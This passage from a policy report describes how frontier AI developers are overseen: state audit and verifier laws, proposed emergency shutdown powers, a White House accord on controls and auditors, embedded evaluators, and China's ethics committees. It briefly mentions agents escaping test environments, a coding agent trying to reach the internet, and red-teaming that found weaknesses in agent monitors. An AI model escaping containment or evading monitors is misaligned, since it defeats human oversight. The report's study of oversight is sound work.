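| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly from 2028 |

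Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. The audit does not have to cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section. The auditor describes any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the developer could improve. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

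The audit checks compliance, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass while releasing a dangerous model. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. At OpenAI, the auditor might examine a safety committee that can only make recommendations and is appointed by executives who can overrule it. An auditor could therefore tell the public that a company's reviewers have too little power, even if the company has followed its own rules.

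Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Researchers have studied this conflict of interest in experiments with auditors in other industries. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on its premises. State officials can request the audit report, but the copy they receive may be redacted.

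Few organisations may be ready to do this work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack the required independence or experience of formal audits. Legislators moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that they also clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic, which would itself be audited, and others.

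Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts rather than safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### California's verifiers and auditors

California took up outside review again in 2026 with two laws, both signed on September 9. SB 813 creates a process for certifying "independent verification organizations", which would assess whether AI systems are safe. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law's framework as voluntary.

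An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission, with two members from AI businesses, to write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for safety. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The final law gives the commission's work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which has until January 1, 2028 to certify the first verifiers.

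Anthropic wanted to go further. In 2024 it had argued for developing outside testing gradually, because nobody yet knew which standards would work. By June 2026, according to the committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory tests of the most powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed.

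METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to make a verifier independent. OpenAI let METR use a model for free, and that model came from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Without OpenAI's help, METR would have had to pay for the analysis itself and perhaps use a less capable model to search the records.

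### Proposals after the Hugging Face attack

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and asked experts for recommendations within two months. Under the order, described in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), they must consider placing verifiers inside AI companies and having them check the documents companies file with the state. The order also revived the shutdown requirement from the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

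The governor released the recommendations on November 18, and none of them is law. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts want the state to license verifiers and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. If the state assigned verifiers, it would remove much of that pressure, though a verifier would still depend on the company for access and explanations.

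Random Lengths News reported that, under the recommendations, the state would also set baseline standards and verifiers would test models throughout training, development and release. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, an auditor can hold a company only to the act and to the framework the company wrote. If California adopted baseline standards, a company could no longer protect itself by promising very little in its framework.

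Other proposals would:

- shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and require companies to report more kinds of incident
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees
- make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and let the state limit the use of AI to design AI
- require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency.

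The most far-reaching proposal would let officials order a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. In practice, the power would be limited because an order couldn't recall copies of a model that people around the world had already downloaded.

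Starting December 7, legislators can introduce bills based on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's 2025 working group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal.

### Enforcement and incident data

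So far, the public can learn little about how the state laws work. California's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 1, 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. California must combine and anonymize the reports, so its summary may show how often incidents happen but not which companies had them. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests. California's attorney general must also begin publishing a summary of whistleblower reports in 2027.

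Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. California's attorney general has not said whether the state is investigating OpenAI's alleged breach of the law, and the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on much older kinds of legal claim. For now, the best public evidence about incidents comes from developers' disclosures, outside investigators and that lawsuit.

### The argument over state rules

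The Trump administration and many Republicans want one national policy instead of separate state laws. A developer usually offers the same model nationwide, so each additional state law can add legal work without making the model safer. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed banning state regulation of AI for ten years, partly because they feared that conflicting rules would make the country less competitive. An executive order issued that December put states that regulate AI at risk of losing federal broadband funding, according to Government Technology.

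Technology trade associations opposed SB 813, but OpenAI has endorsed closely matching state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This approach suits a company that can already comply with those laws, and gives it a reason to oppose any state that goes further than the others.

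California's 2025 working group replied that a state can align its rules with those elsewhere and still fulfil its duty to protect its citizens. Governor Gavin Newsom has been blunter, accusing the federal government of an "abject failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight", as quoted in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. California and Illinois do accept the argument against a patchwork of rules within their own borders, since both bar cities and counties from regulating frontier AI themselves.

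The three laws seem to impose only a modest burden so far. They have the same thresholds and require frameworks that cover the same topics, and a company can meet every reporting deadline by following the shortest one. Latham & Watkins expects that, for more than a year, developers already complying in California and New York will not need to spend significantly more to comply in Illinois. The argument that state laws create a patchwork would become stronger if California adopted its own safety standards and Illinois or New York then wrote different ones.

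California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident-reporting rules. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those Illinois requires.

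## The White House accord, internal audit and evaluators on site

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a voluntary promise of outside checks on AI companies. Eleven days earlier, California's governor had ordered state agencies to speed up such checks. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump told federal agencies on the day of the signing to use the new term instead. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the White House pledges of 2023, did not sign.

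The 2023 pledges dealt largely with testing models before release. The accord is more about whether a company's safety controls work, and who checks them.

### Four layers of checks

Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the dates for each layer, which the companies and members of the administration's AI task force agreed on at a meeting on December 3.

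| Layer | What the company commits to | Agreed dates |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for introducing the controls by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
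| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the staff running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

Suppose a company has a program that watches its coding agents and alerts staff when one tries to reach the open internet. The engineers who run the program belong to the first layer. The internal team might stage a hundred forbidden attempts and count the alerts. The outside auditor could repeat the test with different attempts and check whether anyone reads the alerts. If the program misses one group of agents, the board committee hears about it and presses executives until they fix the program.

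By the end of January, a company should therefore have a team, an auditor and written standards, and perhaps have held a board meeting. It does not need a finished audit, because the White House announced no date for one. A committee that meets on time may have only a few weeks of the auditor's work to consider.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test the controls and whether anyone must publish the results. One auditor could spend months attacking a company's monitoring software while another spent a week reading a different company's policies, and both companies could say they had kept their promise.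 If neither published its audit report, outsiders would struggle to tell how thorough each audit had been.

The accord gives nobody an explicit power to stop a release. The board committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", which a determined committee could treat as grounds for delaying a launch. But a company can release a model without waiting for its auditor or its committee, and the accord has no rule for what the committee must do about a serious problem. The EU code goes further by allowing signatories to proceed only after they find the risks acceptable.

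The Federal Trade Commission might still be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It would be easier to show that a company never hired an auditor than that its controls were not "robust", a word the accord does not define. Trump did not mention the commission when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

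The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility but worries that the government's powers have no clear limits. A company cannot know whether a clean audit would protect it from a lawsuit, or whether a bad one might lead to export controls like those the government imposed on two Anthropic models in June. It is also unclear what would happen if a new developer reached the frontier and declined to sign.

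In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) questions whether an approach that seemed plausible in 2023 is enough after a summer in which agents escaped their test environments. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic, told him that the Biden administration had known voluntary promises would not be enough. The administration followed the pledges with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

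The accord marked a change in the Trump administration's attitude to outside evaluators. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best placed to review AI models. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Trump has now endorsed outside review in principle, although the companies will choose the reviewers.

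### Internal audit

The accord's internal team would do much of what other industries call internal audit. Internal auditors work for the company but apart from the staff who run its controls. They check whether those controls work, and they report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the profession to the 1930s and describes it as now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

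While a safety researcher tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon, an auditor checks whether the company ran that test when its framework required it, whether the results reached the people deciding on the release, and whether the safeguards they ordered are switched on. An auditor who compared the records of Anthropic's biology filters with a full list of the company's traffic might have noticed much sooner that the filters were not running on contractors' conversations.

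Few AI companies had promised internal audits by 2025. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For internal audit, Microsoft scored 50%, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%. The other seven companies scored zero.

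These percentages measure what each company had put in writing. A listed company almost certainly has internal auditors for its accounts, but it would score zero if its safety framework gave them no role. A company could also score well and then ignore its auditors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective, so a difference of 15 points between two companies may mean little. The seven zeros are more informative, because companies use these documents to explain how they will manage their most severe risks.

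The same study scored companies on whether they had an executive devoted to risk. Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75%, three other companies scored 25% and the remaining eight scored zero. Across all the governance criteria, the median company scored 20%, but a company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from established industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, the companies could have improved their governance scores by adopting existing practices.

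### How an AI company could organise its auditors

Gomez and colleagues considered what an internal audit team at an AI developer should examine. Auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence, for example by checking whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can do. But this work needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release, and its conclusions go out of date when people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, costs less, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills it requires.

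Governance is the cheapest to audit and changes the least. An auditor might check whether a safety committee met before each launch, or whether executives who overruled it recorded their reasons. These checks would reveal little about the model's abilities, so Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining all three kinds of audit. Combining them costs the most, but one audit may catch a weakness that another misses.

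Auditors in other fields commonly work on a yearly cycle, which would be slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company might release three between annual audits. They therefore recommend auditing some subjects more often than others. An annual check of the board's procedures might be enough, while safeguards against misuse would need checking far more often.

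The company must also decide who will do the audit. Its own staff can examine sensitive code with less risk of a leak, but they depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is more independent but gives thieves another possible target. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls how much each can see. The specialists could study the most sensitive material in a "clean room", a closed environment that logs who enters and lets no material out.

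The EU code already calls for someone to give the board this kind of assurance. The accord's internal team could do this too, since the board committee would receive its reports. But the accord does not settle who can appoint or dismiss the team's leader. If the head of research could do both, the team would have little of the independence expected of internal auditors.

### The first evaluators on site

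Internal auditors, however independent, are employees of the company they audit. Outside evaluators are more independent of the company but usually see less, because most have tested AI models through an API, which lets them send a model questions and receive its answers. They can learn what the model is able to do, but not which permissions the company's own agents have or whether staff respond to alerts.

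An embedded assessment is meant to combine independence from the company with access to its work. Outside evaluators work at the company, usually in its offices, and can use its systems, read its documents and talk to its staff much as an employee could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments, both led by METR.

In a trial run, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The employee found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR thought one of them would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is good evidence that inside access helps. METR published an account on March 26, 2026, which Charnock and colleagues give as an example of a report with sensitive details removed.

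The second was METR's six-day visit to OpenAI in July and August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. One of the three investigators was a contractor, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The team had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments because the earlier data had limitations, according to a passage from METR's report that a reader quotes under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

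The investigators had less access than an employee might. Charnock and colleagues note that they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They could ask OpenAI how it had compiled the records it gave them, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts. Three people could not read everything in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

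At OpenAI, the evaluators wrote the report, subject to the company's redactions, and METR stated how far these affected its conclusions. It did the same in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers still cannot see what a company removed, but the evaluators tell them whether it was important.

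Since those trials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, a weaker commitment.

These promises are separate from the accord. Sanger writes that the accord's signers agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, but the text The Tribune quotes commits them only to "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could meet that commitment with an auditor who works entirely off site.

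### Duration, timing, disclosure and escalation

A promise to let evaluators in leaves most of the details open. Charnock and colleagues set out the main choices.

| Choice | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | A continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
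| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Escalation | No procedure, or referral to a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government | A senior employee reviews the findings; serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to government if that fails |

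The main argument for continuous assessment is that the company keeps changing its systems. An evaluator who visits for three weeks may report a weakness and leave before anyone has repaired it, whereas one who stays can test the repair and check whether the next model gets around it. A resident evaluator also already knows the systems and has legal agreements in place, so an investigation can start sooner if something goes wrong. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits as a temporary substitute.

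They want evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of a company's internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work. If the company refuses a request, it should explain why.

They would let the company remove sensitive information from the report but give the evaluators the final say over the rest. The company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. They also mention a much weaker arrangement, an exit clause that lets a company withdraw before the findings come out. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the reports that the public most needs to see.

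Under the escalation plan, the company must name a senior employee who is accountable for its response, and publish which recommendations it will adopt. The evaluators can take a concern to people with more power, but they cannot stop a release themselves.

### What companies stand to lose

Companies have practical reasons to hesitate about letting evaluators work on site. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or learn how engineers solve a difficult problem, then take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, supervised access and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States already have to wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they examined. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might pose less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move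 to a competitor straight away.

On-site work can also reduce a security risk. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and a thief who stole them might be able to access the model. An evaluator in the company's offices can instead use a machine that the company controls.

Protecting a company from what evaluators discover is harder. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might also order the release of an evaluator's findings. Confidentiality agreements and rules for handling court orders can help, but Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will have to bear much of this risk. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

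There are also few organisations able to do the work. Evaluators who spend months inside one company have less time for other research and for testing models before release. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to eventually increase the supply of evaluators, but six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

### Who chooses the evaluator

Even an evaluator with complete access may hesitate to use it. METR's Rif Saurous described to California legislators the "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, and the OpenAI assessment shows how that pressure could arise. OpenAI agreed to the visit, the scope and the return trips, and it supplied the records. METR worked without pay, which removed one kind of dependence, but it will still need OpenAI's permission to come back.

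An evaluator under this pressure might write nothing false but still leave out a harsh, uncertain conclusion or decide not to ask for one more set of records. Outsiders would find such choices almost impossible to detect. Agreeing in advance on access and publication would help, because the company could not then withdraw them partway through in response to an awkward question, though it could still decline to renew the arrangement.

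California's expert panel would give the state a role in licensing and perhaps assigning auditors. The Cato Institute, however, counts a company's freedom to choose its auditor among the accord's strengths, because it avoids the problems of government licensing. The National Law Review thinks an auditor chosen by the company can do meaningful work, but that its credibility will depend on rules protecting its independence, which the accord lacks.

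The case for assignment is stronger for AI than for many other industries, because a handful of developers provide nearly all the work and an evaluator who offends one of them has few other potential clients. But a government might pass over some of the most experienced evaluators for political reasons, as the Trump administration's earlier suspicion of safety groups suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem, because a state must consent to each inspector who checks its civilian nuclear sites.

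### Proposals for federal law

The accord's signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start". But Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord, and Congress had reached an impasse, according to Duball. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological advances had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete. The Cato Institute notes that some proposals in Congress would, like the accord, have independent verifiers audit companies' safety measures.

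Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure passing it would be better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous releases while making it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. Amodei replied to Calvin at length and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

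In November 2026, Amodei proposed a stricter law in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give reviewers time to examine the model before its heaviest internal use. Amodei opposes a general pause.

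Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. The objection has some force, because an established developer can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a newcomer to the frontier. The leaked bill also gives critics a reason to examine Anthropic's proposals closely. But the November plan would let the government halt Anthropic's own training, a strange power for the company to request if it only wanted to hold back competitors.

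## China's required ethics committees at AI companies

In China, some AI projects need approval before they start, and the first approval usually comes from the company's own ethics committee. The requirement comes from trial rules on science and technology ethics that ten government, scientific and military bodies published in October 2023. The rules took effect that December and cover companies, universities, research institutes and hospitals.

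CGTN's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023), a report from a Chinese state broadcaster, lists unclear responsibilities, nonstandard procedures and imperfect mechanisms as the problems the rules were supposed to fix. The Communist Party and the central government had called for stronger ethics governance across science in March 2022, according to the industry ministry's explanation of the later AI rules. China's committees therefore began as part of a general plan for science, whereas much of the American and European regulation of AI safety built on policies AI companies had already written.

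### Who needs a committee

The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (CSET translation, 2025) require an organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. The rules do not define "sensitive", so a company that adds AI to ordinary office software might reasonably conclude that it doesn't need a committee. An organisation without a suitable committee can ask another organisation's committee to review its projects.

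A committee must have at least seven members, including technical specialists, people trained in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The company must give the committee staff, office space and money, and make sure it can work independently. However, the rules do not specify who appoints the members or set a minimum share of outsiders, so a company's own employees can form the majority.

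### How a project gets approved

Suppose a company wants to build an AI system that decides, mostly by itself, the order in which doctors see emergency patients. The project leader first assesses the risks, using a method the committee has written. If the assessment shows that the project could raise ethical problems in areas such as health, public order or the environment, the leader must apply for a review. The application describes the project's purpose, plan, staff and funding, any conflicts of interest, the possible risks, and the team's plans for preventing them and responding to emergencies.

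At least five members must attend the review meeting. They can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask the team to revise and resubmit it, or refuse it. Every decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, so at a meeting of five, any two can prevent approval. Outside advisers may attend but not vote. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and an applicant who disagrees can appeal only to the same committee.

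Two committee members can review a minimal-risk project by themselves, but if they object or disagree, the project goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours. After approving a project, the committee reviews it again at least once a year and can suspend or end the work.

The hospital system also needs a second review, because it makes decisions that affect people's health with little human involvement. The 2023 rules list seven kinds of research that require this step, and three of them concern AI or closely related systems:

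- systems that merge humans and computers and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

For the second review, a local or national authority assembles a panel of at least five leading specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the company's committee may not take part. The panel can only approve or refuse the project. It decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within 30 days. The committee then bases its final decision on the panel's opinion. If both reviews take the full time, the company waits about two months. Once the project is under way, the committee must check it at least every six months.

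The company registers its committee on a national platform within 30 days of creating it. It also registers each listed project within 30 days of approval and reports on the committee's work by March 31 every year.

### The AI rules of 2026

The industry ministry and ten other bodies published draft rules for AI, separate from earlier rules, in August 2025. Ten departments issued the final version, also as a trial, and it took effect immediately. Xinhua announced it on April 3, 2026, in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The table uses English translations of the draft (CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, 2026) and the final text (Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*).

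| | 2023 rules | Draft AI rules, August 2025 | Final AI rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | AI organisations whose research involves sensitive areas | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Refers back to the 2023 rule |
| Risks the application must assess | Possible ethical risks | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from the expected application |
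| Possible decisions | Approve, approve with changes, revise and resubmit, refuse | Approve, revise and resubmit, refuse | Same as the draft |
| Outside review centres | An idea to explore | May review projects for other organisations | May not do both the first and second review of a project |
| Penalties | Existing laws, none named | Existing laws, naming the one on scientific progress | Also names the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

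The final version seems to require a committee only at organisations with sensitive research. Its article on committees refers to the 2023 rule, which covers only those organisations. A later article covers what an organisation without a committee should do, which would make little sense if every organisation had to have one. Geopolitechs, which analyses Chinese technology policy, instead interprets the final version as requiring a committee at every company that develops AI.

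The final rules adapt the application to AI by requiring a team to describe how its algorithms work, where its data comes from, how it will test the system, what products it expects to make and who will use them. The committee considers human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy, which the draft did not treat as a separate subject. To assess control, for example, the committee asks whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and whether users can intervene.

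The review centres could help small companies that cannot find seven suitable committee members. A company chooses and commissions its centre, so the centre may face some of the same pressure as outside auditors in the United States. The ban on doing both reviews at least stops a centre from checking its own work.

The change to the risk assessment may matter more. The draft would have required a team to consider how people might misuse its system, which is the main concern in Western safety frameworks for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The final text mentions only the expected application. A committee can still ask about misuse, but a team can probably meet the written requirement without raising it.

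### Approving a project or measuring a model

China's ethics review starts when someone plans a project that might cause ethical problems, whereas Western safety frameworks mostly call for action when a model reaches a capability threshold. Committees at American universities similarly approve research on human subjects before it begins.

Because it reviews projects, a Chinese committee can object before a company has spent money on training a model. Its review covers development work whether or not the company releases the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have both struggled to review models that stay inside the company. A committee can also examine matters that a test of dangerous abilities would miss, such as biased training data or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

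Nobody knows before training exactly what a large model will be able to do. A company might get approval for a programming assistant that later turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems. Under a Western framework, a test for hacking ability should reveal this before release. In China, the project leader must report changes in risk, but the rules do not require a standard test that would reveal this change. If the leader notices nothing, the committee might not look at the project again for a year.

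The second review has the same weakness, because its list describes kinds of systems rather than levels of ability. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an analysis by a European standards office, notes that the list resembles the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act but is broader and serves only to trigger further review. A chatbot that could sway public opinion would fit the second of the list's three AI entries, but a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen would not clearly fit any of them.

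That entry also reflects a political purpose. CSET's introduction to the draft describes the reviews as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". A committee may therefore stop a project for reasons unrelated to what Western developers call safety.

### Separate checks on public AI services

China also has older state checks on AI services, which companies can easily confuse with ethics review. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, rules on recommendation algorithms have applied since March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual people, since January 2023. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the authorities and, under the 2022 rules, also carry out a security assessment.

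The filing requirement depends on the service a company offers to the public, while the ethics review requirement depends on the research or development it plans. A public chatbot may need both, while an experimental system that never leaves the laboratory may need only the ethics review.

Under the 2026 rules, a company may skip the second review, by outside experts, if a filing, registration or approval process already requires compliance with ethics. The company's committee must still carry out the first review. The industry ministry presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies, and it would avoid some duplicate work. But the services that must file are much the same as those listed for expert review because of their influence on public opinion. Many of the most widely used chatbots might therefore never go before an expert panel, and officials would have to examine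 the ethical questions as part of the filing.

Geopolitechs also reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but its translation of the rules contains no such requirement.

### Committees at SenseTime, Soul and Alibaba

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, set up its ethics committee in January 2020, more than three years before the rules. An earlier SenseTime document describes a committee of six, one fewer than the rules later required, including two outside advisers. The company's current description, *AI Ethics and Governance*, gives no number. Internal members are senior leaders of departments closely connected with ethics and governance. The board or at least two internal members nominate the outside members, who come from universities, technology companies or think tanks.

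SenseTime's ethics committee promotes reviews across the company's product lines, covering algorithms, data and social impact. The company publishes handbooks with practical cases, but its description of the committee doesn't mention any product that the committee has refused or changed.

Soul, a social app popular with young people, created its committee on June 23, 2026, almost three months after the AI rules came out. The app lets users talk with AI characters, so emotional dependence is one of its main concerns. The committee assesses new technologies and products in advance, trains staff and handles ethical incidents, according to *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). Its outside members specialise in internet governance, ethics, sociology, youth research and law. Small groups of employees from security, product, legal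 and other teams can carry out detailed reviews for the committee.

The report came out three days after the committee began, so it contains no committee decisions. Some of the protections it describes predate the committee. In March, Soul introduced reminders for people who spend a long time talking to AI, and in May it clarified its rules on AI use. The committee might still make later changes easier to get through the company.

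Soul's chief technology officer, Tao Ming, chairs its ethics committee. Alibaba's chief technology officer at the time, Cheng Li, likewise headed the technology ethics committee that the company created with seven independent experts, and, according to Alibaba Cloud, wanted it to become a "gatekeeper for tech innovation". A chief technology officer understands the systems and can get engineers to cooperate, but also wants the company's projects to succeed. The EU code addresses this conflict by asking for an executive who monitors risk without running research or products. China's rules require committee members to withdraw from a review when they have a conflict of interest, but the rules do not bar the head of technology from leading the committee.

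Alibaba now also manages technology ethics as a sustainability issue. Alibaba Group's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future* lists three working groups under a steering committee, covering technology ethics, supply chains and diversity.

### Can the committees say no?

A Chinese ethics committee has more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations to executives. The committee can refuse a project or end one that is already running, and the rules give the chief executive no right to overrule a refusal. A company breaks the rules if it starts a project without a required approval, goes beyond what the committee approved, or interferes with the review.

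The company pays for the committee, probably chooses its members and employs many of them. A member whose career depends on the chief technology officer may find it difficult to vote against a project the officer favours. The company is also mainly responsible for investigating its own breaches, although a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion. SESEC notes that the AI rules rely on penalties in existing laws rather than creating new ones.

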